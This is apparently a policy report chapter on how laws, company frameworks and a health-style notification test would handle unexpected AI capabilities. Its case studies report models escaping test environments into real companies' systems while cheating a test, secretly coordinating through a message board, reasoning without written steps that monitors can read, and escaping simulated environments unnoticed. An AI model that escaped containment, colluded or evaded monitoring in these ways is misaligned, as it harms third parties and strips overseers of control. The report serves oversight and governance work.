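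SB 53 has a second reporting channel that does not depend on harm. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they specify. The state could learn this way that an unreleased model is dangerously good at hacking, though the news could be three months old. The summaries also cover only catastrophic risk as the law defines it, so the company could leave out the author-naming model, which does not help build weapons, commit crimes on its own or escape anyone's control.

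New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 was broader than California's law. It covered several kinds of incident, such as a model acting without a user's request or a critical failure of controls, if they gave demonstrable evidence of a greater risk of serious harm. The governor signed the bill in December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley. The amended text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* replaces the original list with California's four triggers, almost word for word.

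New York developers must report faster, within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, even if they have not finished investigating. This makes it harder for a developer to delay a report by continuing to assess the incident, as a health ministry can under the IHR. If a large developer fails to report, the state can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

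Both laws apply only to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Developers need a number like this to know whether the law covers them, but the amount of computation is not a direct measure of a model's ability. As training methods improve, a new model may match an older one's abilities using far less computation, and so fall below the threshold. California encourages developers to report incidents with models below the threshold but does not require it.

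### What the European rules add

The EU AI Act has two duties to report a "serious incident". Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report to the national authorities that supervise products on the market. Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the start date. But an amendment in force since July has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 73 will probably have little practical effect before then.

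The duty in Article 55 matters more for unexpected capabilities, because it covers the most powerful general-purpose models. Providers of these models must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models, according to Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

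Under the definition that DLA Piper (2025) quotes, a serious incident must have led to harm: a death, serious damage to someone's health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The law firm adds that the Act leaves many of these terms undefined or vague, and that industry has criticised the confusion. A company with a motive to stay silent could exploit that vagueness, as a health ministry could under Annex 2.

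The Commission has published a voluntary code of practice that fills in the details for general-purpose models. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia article, explains that regulators assume a provider following the code meets the corresponding legal requirements. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it. According to Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which reproduces the part on the most powerful models, a signatory must send its first report within these limits:

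- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft or escape of model weights
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for other serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights

The period starts when the company learns or reasonably suspects that its model was involved. The company then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident. The five-day limit fills a gap in the American laws because stolen weights count as a breach even before anyone has used them to hurt people.

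#### An open-ended duty that starts at release

The code also contains these laws' closest equivalent to Annex 2's box for any other event. Before putting a model on the market, a signatory writes a Model Report for the AI Office that describes what the model can do and justifies the view that its risks are acceptable. The company must update the report if it later has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this justification. This applies even if nobody has been harmed and the capability involved is not on a list. The code's examples include a material change in the model's capabilities, a near miss, and any development suggesting that the original assessment was materially inaccurate.

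This duty would probably cover the author-naming model if the company discovered the ability after release. The AI Act's idea of systemic risk includes negative effects on fundamental rights, and exposing anonymous critics of governments is an obvious example. The code also requires companies to run open-ended tests aimed at finding "unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties".

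But the testers in the example found the ability before release. The company does not have to send the AI Office its first Model Report until it places the model on the market. If the office agrees, it can send an interim version then and the full report up to 15 business days later. If the company keeps the model for its own use, it may never have to send one. After release, it must complete an update to the report within "a reasonable amount of time" and give the AI Office access within five business days of confirming the update. So a company could take weeks to decide what a surprising result means.

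The Commission does learn early that a powerful model exists. Under Article 52 of the Act, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks once a model has "high-impact capabilities", or once the provider knows that it will have them. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider does not have to describe any particular ability in the notification. Independent experts on the Act's scientific panel may also alert the AI Office if they suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU. They don't have to wait for the company, but they first have to hear about the model's abilities.

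Signatories must also estimate when they will have a model that reaches a higher risk level than any of their existing ones, and explain their reasoning. The AI Office receives these forecasts unredacted. They could help it recognise unexpected developments, such as a capability that arrives two years before the company forecast it. The code does not make an early arrival a separate trigger, though it would often be a reason to revise the Model Report.

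The experts who led the drafting of this part of the code doubted that the AI Office had the capacity for this kind of work, which matters because a report has little effect if nobody at the receiving office can judge it. In a statement accompanying the text, they wrote that it was "nobody's job" there to scan the frontier of AI development, and they recommended a unit for technical foresight.

#### The OECD's common form

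The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich democracies, published *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* in February 2025. The framework sets out 29 criteria for describing an incident so that countries can compare reports, but it doesn't require anyone to file one. The European Commission sought to align its rules with the framework in its draft guidance on Article 73 of the EU AI Act, according to its *AI Act Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template*.

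The OECD's definitions are broader than those in the laws. They distinguish an "AI incident", in which harm has occurred, from an "AI hazard", which could plausibly lead to an incident. The author-naming model might well count as a hazard. If legislators wanted companies to report dangers before they cause harm, they could start from "AI hazard", a term governments have already discussed.

### The thresholds that companies set for themselves

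The leading developers Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework naming capabilities that would call for stronger safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes such frameworks as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. That helps explain why the same dangers, especially weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, recur on the lists.

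Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July, has four thresholds. One covers models that significantly help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapons, and another covers models that can replace the rare experts needed to develop new types. A third covers AI systems with enough access and skill to carry out catastrophic sabotage. The fourth covers systems that can automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams.

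Anthropic promises to publish its analysis within 30 days if it determines that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks than those in its published analyses. The promise applies only to risks from sabotage and automated research. A jump in an internal model's knowledge of biological weapons would not trigger the 30-day deadline, although Anthropic would have to publish an analysis if it released a significantly more capable model to the public.

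The policy does not commit Anthropic to telling a government when a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic does plan to share recommendations about the most worrying biological threats with policymakers. Officials can also read its published analyses, but only when everyone else can, and possibly with redactions. A confidential notice could include details that the company should not publish, which is one reason the IHR keep a state's first notification private.

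Under its framework, OpenAI tracks three categories of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes "High" as a capability that could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and "Critical" as one that could create unprecedented ones. OpenAI also lists research topics for which it has not set thresholds, such as a model's ability to copy itself or to underperform deliberately in tests.

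In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. OpenAI made the announcement one day after concluding that it could not rule this out. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives transparency towards the public and security experts as the reason for the announcement and mentions no legal duty to inform a government. The company also said it would work with government agencies to test the model. A company can therefore voluntarily report a dangerous capability within a day, before it causes any harm.

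The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework comes closest to a promise to notify. Its thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, include ones for weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the automation of AI research. If a model reaches one of these levels and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, the company "aims" to share information with the appropriate government authorities where this would help develop safe AI. The framework sets no deadline, and Google DeepMind itself decides whether its safeguards have reduced the risk enough.

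Applying a named threshold still requires judgment. Anthropic has revised its threshold for automated research twice since February 2026 and concedes that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". The current version depends partly on whether the pace of AI progress has doubled and whether AI plausibly caused much of the change. Careful researchers could disagree about that as easily as health officials could disagree about whether a dengue outbreak is serious.

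The American laws could make a voluntary promise binding. SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the framework they publish, and New York can fine a developer that breaks its own. A company that wrote a duty to notify the government into such a framework would have to honour it, which may discourage companies from including one. Anthropic covers its compliance with laws such as SB 53 in documents separate from its policy, and ConductAtlas (2026) shows that OpenAI has a separate Frontier Governance Framework, so it is uncertain how far the states could enforce the promises in the companies' better-known documents.

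### Which triggers would catch a harmless surprise

The table shows how each trigger applies to the author-naming model at the time the testers discovered the ability. The model had not been released, had caused no harm and was not on anyone's list.

| Trigger | Who reports to whom, and how fast | Would it catch the model? |
|---|---|---|
| **Named harms** | | |
| SB 53: death, injury or catastrophic harm | Developer to California's Office of Emergency Services, 15 days | No |
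| RAISE Act: the same harms | Developer to New York's Department of Financial Services, 72 hours | No |
| EU Article 73: serious incident | Provider of a high-risk system to a national authority, at most 15 days | No |
| EU Article 55 and code: serious incident | Provider of a powerful general-purpose model to the AI Office, 2 to 15 days | No |
| OECD: AI incident | Voluntary | No |
| **Named capabilities and behaviour** | | |
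| SB 53 and RAISE Act: deception of the developer | As for harms | No, unless the model also deceived its developer and this raised catastrophic risk |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act: catastrophic risk from internal use | Large developer to the same state offices, usually every three months | No |
| Anthropic: biological and chemical weapons, sabotage, automated research | Company to the public, 30 days for some internal models | No |
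| OpenAI: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, self-improvement | At the company's discretion | No |
| Google DeepMind: Critical Capability Levels | Company to governments, as an aim without a deadline | No |
| **Open-ended clauses** | | |
| EU code: assessment of risk no longer holds | Provider to the AI Office, five business days after confirming the update | Only once the model is on the market |
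| EU AI Act: alert from the scientific panel | Experts to the AI Office, no deadline | Possibly, if the experts hear of it |
| OECD: AI hazard | Voluntary | Possibly |

If the testers had instead found that the model was exceptionally good at hacking, OpenAI's framework would cover that ability by name, and a large developer would probably have to include it in its next summary to California. The developer still would not have to send an incident report to California or New York, because nobody has been hurt and the model has not deceived its developer. None of the binding rules requires a prompt report about an unreleased model just because it is capable of serious harm.

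Legislators had sensible reasons to start by requiring reports of harm. A death or a stolen file is easier to verify than an ability, and each new model can do many things that the last one could not. If companies had to report every unexpected ability, the AI Office might receive hundreds of reports about trivial skills and overlook an important one. Annex 2 also produces many false alarms, even though health officials have far more experience judging outbreaks than regulators have judging AI models.

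Yet reporting only after harm occurs loses most of the possible warning time. Doctors can notice a virus only after it has infected people, but a company can discover a dangerous ability in a laboratory months before the public has access to the model. In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to give the government their safety test results, whether or not anyone had been harmed, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

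### Whether governments have to tell each other

California's Attorney General or Office of Emergency Services "may" send a report to the federal government, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and national security, but they do not have to. New York's office may likewise pass reports to "other governmental entities". Neither law requires anyone to inform another country. California's emergency office must also produce an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, starting in January 2027, and New York's must do the same from 2028. These annual reports will contain only anonymised and combined information, so a foreign government could not use them to respond to a particular model.

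The EU's AI Act requires member governments to report certain AI problems, but only within the EU. Under Article 73, national authorities must immediately notify the Commission of any serious incident. Under Article 79, an authority that finds a risky AI system violating the Act must inform the Commission and the other member states if the problem extends beyond its borders. Article 79 applies even if no one has been harmed, but only to a system that is already in use or on sale and has been found to violate the Act. Neither article would therefore cover an unreleased model with a surprising ability.

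The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI covers a wider range of issues, but its duty to share information is looser. Its parties are to exchange useful information, "as appropriate", about AI that could significantly affect human rights, democracy or the rule of law, including risks that arise in research. The convention has no list of events to report and no deadline, so a government that does not report the author-naming model could argue that sharing the information was not appropriate.

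The IHR already require states to notify some harms that AI might cause. If somebody used an AI model to design a virus and people fell ill, the affected state would have to apply Annex 2 regardless of the disease's origin. The Regulations also define an event to include an occurrence that "creates a potential for disease". Read very literally, that includes a model that lets amateurs make dangerous viruses. Probably no health ministry would read the text that way, and most focal points would never hear about the model. Even this reading would not cover abilities unrelated to health, such as identifying who wrote an anonymous text.

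The chairs who drafted the European code urged the AI Office to use the "unique information" it receives to engage much more actively with other countries, while protecting trade secrets. They did not propose a duty to notify or an event that would trigger one.

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee, Kraprayoon and colleagues, 2024) proposes a reporting system triggered by evidence of a capability that could seriously affect public safety or security. Developers and others who find such evidence would report it to a central coordinator, who would pass noteworthy reports to those able to prepare defences. Security researchers similarly disclose software flaws to the people who can fix them before telling the public. The system would cover a dangerous ability found before release, and perhaps the author-naming model too. But the proposal is for the United States and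 does not require the country to warn anyone abroad.

At a meeting in Venice in September 2024, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a group of scientists from China, the West and elsewhere, proposed an international agreement. National AI safety authorities would commit to registering models, reporting incidents and setting "tripwires", levels of capability that would call for action. Incident reporting alone would have the same weakness as laws that require a report only after harm has occurred, but tripwires could prompt action earlier. The proposal did not specify which capabilities would count, how quickly a government would have to report one, or whether a capability not named in advance could trigger a report.

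## How a test like Annex 2 would handle unexpected AI capabilities

No government has tried an instrument like Annex 2 on AI capabilities, so nobody knows how often it would miss a danger or raise a false alarm. The available evidence comes from analogies with health and from applying the criteria to past AI events.

*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) is the closest published proposal and draws partly on Annex 2. It uses eight criteria to decide whether an AI incident needs an international response. A few conditions lead straight to escalation. For other incidents, officials consider how severe the harm is, whether it could cross borders and whether it is reversible, then escalate, issue a lower-level alert or take no action.

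Gomez and colleagues tried their criteria on ten documented cases, including AI-assisted espionage and a flood of sexualised deepfakes. They rated five for escalation, two for an alert and three for no action. The team applied the criteria themselves and accept that other assessors might decide differently. None of the cases was a capability that testers had found in an unreleased model, so the exercise is only weak evidence of how the criteria would handle unexpected capabilities.

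### The four criteria in AI terms

The table translates each criterion of Annex 2 into a question about an AI system. Some of the wording is based on published rules or proposals, and the rest is illustrative.

| Criterion in Annex 2 | Question about an AI capability | Origin of the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Serious public health impact | Could it cause severe harm, even if it has hurt nobody yet? | Adapted from published definitions and proposals |
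| Unusual or unexpected event | Does it depart clearly from forecasts or from earlier evaluations? | "Earlier evaluations" is close to published wording; "forecasts" is an illustration |
| Significant risk of international spread | Are developers or users in other countries likely to have it soon? | Illustration, loosely based on a published criterion about the spread of harm |
| Significant risk of travel or trade restrictions | Are foreign governments likely to restrict the model, its developer or related trade? | Illustration |

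Suppose two yes answers require a notification, as in Annex 2. The developer would notify its own government, which would apply the same test to decide whether to tell other governments.

The question about severe harm has the firmest basis. The OECD's term "AI hazard" already covers events that could plausibly lead to harm, and Gomez and colleagues include near misses among their eight criteria.

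For the second question, *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) offers a possible standard. A company would write a "national security case" for its system and consult it later to judge whether an event counts as an incident. Gomez and colleagues considered using novelty as a criterion but rejected it because novelty alone does not justify an international response. That objection is weaker under a two-of-four rule, where no single answer is enough to require notification.

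The third question is whether the capability could spread, whereas Gomez and colleagues ask whether the harm from an incident could cross a border. A capability can spread before it harms anyone. A rival may develop the same capability by similar methods, someone may steal the model, or the developer may release it. If others will have it soon, foreign governments have little time to prepare, which is the best reason for telling them.

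The fourth question is the weakest. In health, it gives WHO a chance to calm other governments before they overreact, but no international body has that job for AI. A company would also have to predict how governments will punish it. Drafters could drop the question and require a yes to two of the remaining three without changing the result in any of the cases below.

### Models that broke into real systems

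On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, according to Fortune (2026), and OpenAI later found that, without its knowledge, they had used an internal message board to help each other.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how staff then reviewed 141,006 of the company's own test runs and found that three models had entered the real systems of three organisations. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had left the models connected. In August the company found a fourth case, from January.

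Meta announced a similar case on 5 August, which Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes to the same kind of setup error as in Anthropic's case. Google's models entered three companies' systems during a test in May. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, notes that the testing firm Irregular ran that test and was also involved in the other three developers' incidents.

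Anthropic's staff could have applied the four questions on 24 July, the day they found the first three cases. The harm so far was real but limited. One model had reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data, and another had published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems. A more capable model making the same mistake could do much more damage, so the answer to the question about severity is yes.

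Assessors would find it harder to agree on the harm already done. The OECD's incident monitor has two entries on Meta's case, both with AI-generated summaries. OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) reports that no damage occurred. But OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) treats the model's changes to the other company's systems as harm to property and a disruption of that company's operations. A duty that begins with actual harm would depend on which entry is right, but both entries lead to the same answer about possible harm.

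It is less clear whether the events were unexpected. Anthropic's models had used basic techniques, so their hacking skill was no surprise. The company first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to a problem with the models, but it changed its view in a fuller assessment in September. It found that the models had tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It also found that its tests before release had not indicated misalignment this severe. Yet it said these were worse instances of known failures, not a new kind.

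A careful assessor could therefore have answered no in July and yes in September about the same events. The disagreement is partly about what "capability" means. If it covers only what a model can do, little was new, but if it also covers what a model is inclined to do, earlier evaluations had been wrong about something important.

The third question was easy to answer by 24 July, because OpenAI had disclosed its own case three days earlier. There is less evidence for answering the fourth. In a letter about Meta's case, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure duties in the United States. The letter is evidence of pressure for domestic regulation, but it is little evidence of what foreign governments would do.

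Severity and spread are enough for a notification, so the dispute over "unexpected" does not matter here. An early warning would also have been useful. Anthropic searched its records only because OpenAI had published what happened. If somebody had noticed the January incident at the time and reported it, Irregular's other clients could have checked their test environments before Google's models broke out in May.

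### A surge in software flaws

More than 100,000 software vulnerabilities had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers still exploit about 1.4% of recorded vulnerabilities, so the number exploited has also roughly doubled.

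Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more flaws in October alone than in any earlier full year. The possible harm is severe, since criminals can use the same AI tools as defenders, and the surge suggests that many people can already find flaws this way. Assessors would probably disagree about whether the surge was unexpected, because security specialists had long expected AI to find flaws, but perhaps not on this scale.

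Two answers are clearly yes, so the surge is notifiable, but it is hard to say what a company should notify, or when. No single flaw counts as the event, and by the time the yearly totals have doubled, every government can already read about it. Gomez and colleagues describe one solution, from EU rules for banks and other financial firms. Under these rules, a firm adds up small incidents with the same apparent cause over a rolling six months and reports them together once they reach the threshold for a major incident.

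For AI, an earlier trigger would be better. A developer could notify when its own tests first show a model finding software flaws much faster than people can repair them. But the warning would help only if somebody could speed up the repairs. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) cites a count of Anthropic's public ledger of AI-found flaws, in which 217 were marked as fixed and 4,866 more had gone to the software's maintainers.

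### A surprising proof that harmed nobody

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). The proof endangers nobody, so it would not meet the test's severity criterion.

Most people had not expected AI to solve such a problem in 2026, so the event counts as unexpected. It was also likely to spread, since others soon had a similar ability. About ten weeks later, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof of a related result. Like the contaminated biscuits, the first proof is notifiable because two of the answers are yes.

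Drafters could prevent this by making severity compulsory, so that a notification needs a yes on severity and at least one other yes. That would cut the patterns of answers that require notification from 11 of 16 to seven. But every notification would then depend on one judgment. Assessors in the London study agreed least often on seriousness, and a company that wanted to stay silent would need to dispute only the severity answer.

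Assessors might disagree about whether the answer to the severity question is no. The proof is harmless, but it shows an ability to keep thousands of agents working on a hard problem for days, which somebody could use to design a weapon. The rule would have to specify whether the "event" is the proof or the ability, because the test gives different results for each. The ability is the better choice for a warning system, although it invites speculation about what other people might do with a model.

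### A trend without a date

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that developers commonly use one AI system to watch another by reading its actions and written reasoning. This works less well if a model can solve hard problems without writing anything.

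*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网科技, gives the study's figures. Without written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was problems that would take about six minutes. In another test, the institute told models to break out of a weakly protected simulated environment while a monitor watched only their actions. Of the attempts that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out, 45% succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

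The 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused, so Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in roughly 16% of all runs. The institute tested a version with its safeguards switched off. The newest model it tested, code-named DERWENT, scored lower, at 32%, but the institute saw no sign that the trend would reverse by itself.

The possible harm is severe, because an unmonitored system can do damage before anyone intervenes, and the decline in monitorability already affects models from more than one developer. The decline itself was expected, but some of it came faster than expected. In May, UK AISI published a study of how oversight could degrade, which it introduced in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some of the properties that make models easy to monitor were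 weakening "faster than we anticipated".

A gradual trend has no specific day on which an official would know to report it. Annex 2 has the same difficulty with antibiotic resistance. Regulators could create such a day by setting a measurable threshold in advance. For example, a developer might have to notify when a new model at least doubles the previous record for reasoning without writing out the steps. GPT-6 Astra would have easily crossed that threshold, and its testers could have named the day. Doubling is an arbitrary choice, but it can be better than having no threshold when a problem worsens gradually.

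### Where the answers agree and where they differ

The fifth case in the table is the invented model that can name the author of almost any anonymous paragraph.

| Event | Severe harm possible? | Unexpected? | Others likely to have it soon? | Foreign restrictions likely? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models entering real systems | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Unclear | Notify |
| Surge in AI-found flaws | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Unclear | Notify, but on no obvious date |
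| Navier–Stokes proof | No for the proof, disputed for the ability | Yes | Yes | Unlikely | Notify, perhaps needlessly |
| Models becoming harder to monitor | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Unclear | Notify, but on no obvious date |
| Author-naming model | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Notify |

All five cases are notifiable. The test flags the author-naming model before its release, when the existing reporting duties do not apply. But a test that marks every case as notifiable does little to distinguish between them. These cases are a biased sample, because people remember striking events. A fair trial would include dozens of ordinary ones, such as a model that becomes slightly better at translating Finnish.

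The third question is the most likely to cause false alarms, because the leading developers are so close in capability that the answer will nearly always be yes. If so, a yes to any one of the other three questions would be enough to meet the two-of-four rule. Drafters could narrow the third question by asking whether others are likely to have the capability before defences against it are ready. That version would still cover the software flaws but probably not the mathematics.

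### When only the company has the facts

Every answer so far relies on facts that somebody chose to publish. A health ministry may hear about an outbreak from a hospital, a journalist or a neighbouring country. But a capability in an unreleased model gives outsiders nothing to notice, so a government has nothing to assess unless the developer discloses it. The British policy institute Chatham House (2026) concludes that private companies control most of the relevant data on AI capabilities and failures.

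Outsiders may not notice even a real intrusion. The two victims that Anthropic first managed to reach had not detected its models in their systems. Huo (2026) described Meta's announcement of its own case as "very brief and vague" in the radio segment *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*. Meta told Fortune that it would publish a full account after investigating. Until then, an official in another country could answer the question about spread, because other developers had reported similar events, but could only guess how severe or unexpected Meta's case was.

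Developers see nearly all the early signs of danger and have the least incentive to report them, which Gomez and colleagues call "detection asymmetry". A developer also may not know what happened to the people affected, so it may be unable to confirm the harm that some laws require before a report is due. This is a strong argument for asking developers about possible harm, which they can estimate from their own tests.

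The health rules also require states to tell WHO within 24 hours of receiving evidence of certain health risks outside their own territory, such as an infected traveller who has arrived from abroad (WHO, 2023). Under a similar duty for AI, the country where a victim is based could raise the alarm about a model developed elsewhere. This would have been little use to victims who had not noticed the intrusion, but it could work for attacks that leave visible damage.

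The duty to notify should also cover governments that test models themselves. A rule written only for companies would have missed an incident that UK AISI disclosed in August, in which AI agents in one of its own tests took sustained action against real people, beyond what their task called for. According to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests and was able to resume most of its work by October.

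### A short list beside the open test

The expert group that revised Annex 2 in 2005 put a disease on the always-notifiable list when any case would meet two criteria anyway. An AI list could follow the same principle. Gomez and colleagues propose three conditions that would lead straight to escalation:

- a model has given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
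- somebody has stolen the weights of a model that could greatly help people misuse it
- an AI system has evaded its developer's control

The Future Society (2026), an AI governance non-profit, argues that "red lines" can define which risks are unacceptable, while incident monitoring provides the evidence for refining them. Such a list and an open test could support each other in the same way. A type of event that repeatedly met the open test's criteria could be added to the list.

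A list's entries may be no clearer than the open criteria. A laboratory can identify a new influenza subtype, but nobody has an equivalent test for "evaded its developer's control". The phrase fits OpenAI's models, which broke out of a closed environment. Whether it fits Anthropic's could be disputed, because they used a connection that was open by mistake, and the company said in July that none had deliberately tried to escape. A list can also narrow people's attention, as the negative Ebola test in Bunia did, so a developer might check only for the named dangers.

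A short list is still worth having if each entry has a test that a developer can complete within a day. The theft of a model's weights comes closest to meeting that condition. Loss of control probably belongs in the open test until people agree on what the term means.

### Worked scenarios

Scenarios would help most with the disputed answers in the table. *Updating the International Health Regulations* (2021), a law article, lists Annex 2's lack of clarity among its main concerns. Gomez and colleagues recommend walking through real incidents in advance to find wording that people cannot apply under time pressure. For example, they say the phrase "infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights" needs a measurable substitute.

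Drafters could go further than WHO did and test the rule before adopting it. They could give officials and company staff in several countries 50 short cases, many of them trivial, and compare thresholds of one, two and three yes answers.

However, WHO has expanded its own set of scenarios without evidence that officials became more consistent. AI scenarios would also become outdated faster than medical ones. An AI system proving a famous theorem would have been a good example of an unexpected capability in 2025, but not by the end of 2026. Somebody would have to revise the set at least once a year, and assessors might still treat an event as unimportant because it resembled none of the examples.

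### When the clock should start

The deadline for reporting a health event starts only once a state has finished its assessment, so a reluctant ministry can delay. WHO's (2023) compilation of amendments lists Russia, Malaysia, India, the United States and New Zealand among the states that proposed the 48-hour limit on assessments. These governments have very different interests, so their support for a similar fix suggests that the loophole is real.

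For AI, *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* proposes that companies notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. Anthropic's dates show what this would have meant:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| January | The earliest of the four incidents takes place |
| 23 July | Staff begin the review, find signs of internet access and stop all cybersecurity tests |
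| 24 July | They identify three incidents |
| 25 July | A 24-hour deadline would have ended |
| 27 July | Anthropic tells Irregular and contacts the three victims; a 72-hour deadline would have ended |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its findings |
| August | It finds the January incident |

The company acted quickly once it knew about the incidents, so a deadline would have gained the victims at most two days. The incidents had gone unnoticed for months, and as with H1N1 influenza and the 2026 Ebola outbreak, most of the delay came before anyone had anything to report.

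The main objection is that a reporting deadline that starts at discovery gives companies a reason not to look for problems. Regulators could address this by requiring developers to monitor their tests and to search their records when another developer reports a problem, as Anthropic did voluntarily. Monitoring will still miss some incidents. Anthropic found that one set of its new monitors would have missed its worst incident because the model's written reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated.

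Reporting quickly also makes reports less accurate. Anthropic's first search missed an incident, and its July account of the causes was too favourable to its models. It later attributed that account's slant partly to its wish to disclose quickly. Reporting in stages would reduce this problem. The EU's cybersecurity directive, as Gomez and colleagues summarise it, requires an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. With similar stages, an AI company could at first report little more than that something serious has probably happened, and could correct that report without penalty.

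### Confidential consultation and the case for secrecy

Some developers will not know whether a result is notifiable. Just as health officials can consult WHO in confidence, an AI company could ask a government institute to help interpret a surprising result. Civil aviation also offers a useful principle. Gomez and colleagues point out that its international rules for investigating accidents aim to prevent the next one rather than assign blame, which they consider essential to getting people to report near misses.

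Secrecy is a bigger problem for AI than for disease. A ministry that reports a new virus gives nobody the means to make it, but rival developers who hear that a model has a new capability learn that it is possible and worth pursuing. A notification could therefore speed up the capability's spread. Companies already guard such knowledge closely. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up its approach to the Navier–Stokes problem after hearing of his unpublished work, while OpenAI denies having seen that work.

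Governments have reasons not to report unexpected AI capabilities. If an American company finds that its model has a powerful new hacking ability, officials may want to keep it for their intelligence agencies, and they would hardly expect China to report one. A central office holding these reports would also be a prime target for spies.

Drafters can reduce these risks by limiting what a notification contains. Foreign governments need to know which systems are in danger, how soon, and what they can do about it, but they rarely need to know how the model works. Even so, a warning that hospitals should replace a certain kind of software reveals that the software probably has a weakness. Governments will probably share more about accidents, such as a faulty test environment, than about abilities with military value. An agreement limited to accidents and to dangers that everyone faces would cover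 less, but more states might comply with it.

Consultation may replace notification. A company could spend months in talks with one institute while other governments hear nothing. States seldom use the equivalent health procedure, so there is little experience of how to prevent this. The simplest protection would be a time limit. If the two sides had not agreed within, say, two weeks that the result was harmless, the company would have to notify.

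### Deciding what counts as unexpected

A health official can compare this month's dengue cases with those of earlier years, but AI regulators have no such record. In its account of a discussion about AI risk thresholds, the OECD notes that the terms used have no universally accepted definitions. It also warns against careless analogies with the nuclear and aviation industries, which work with much more precise figures.

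The EU's code of practice offers a starting point for deciding which AI capabilities are unexpected. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that the code asks companies to define tiers of capability, including at least one that current models have not reached. Regulators could treat a model's capabilities as unexpected if it reached a tier much earlier than the company had forecast.

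Because the company writes its own forecast, it could avoid reporting by predicting every ability for next year, while a more cautious forecaster would have to report constantly. Vague forecasts would make reporting even easier to avoid. AISI's published expectations are a better model, because the institute has no product to protect and admitted when events moved faster than it had expected. A government could collect forecasts from several such bodies and treat an event as unexpected if most of them had forecast it for at least a year later.

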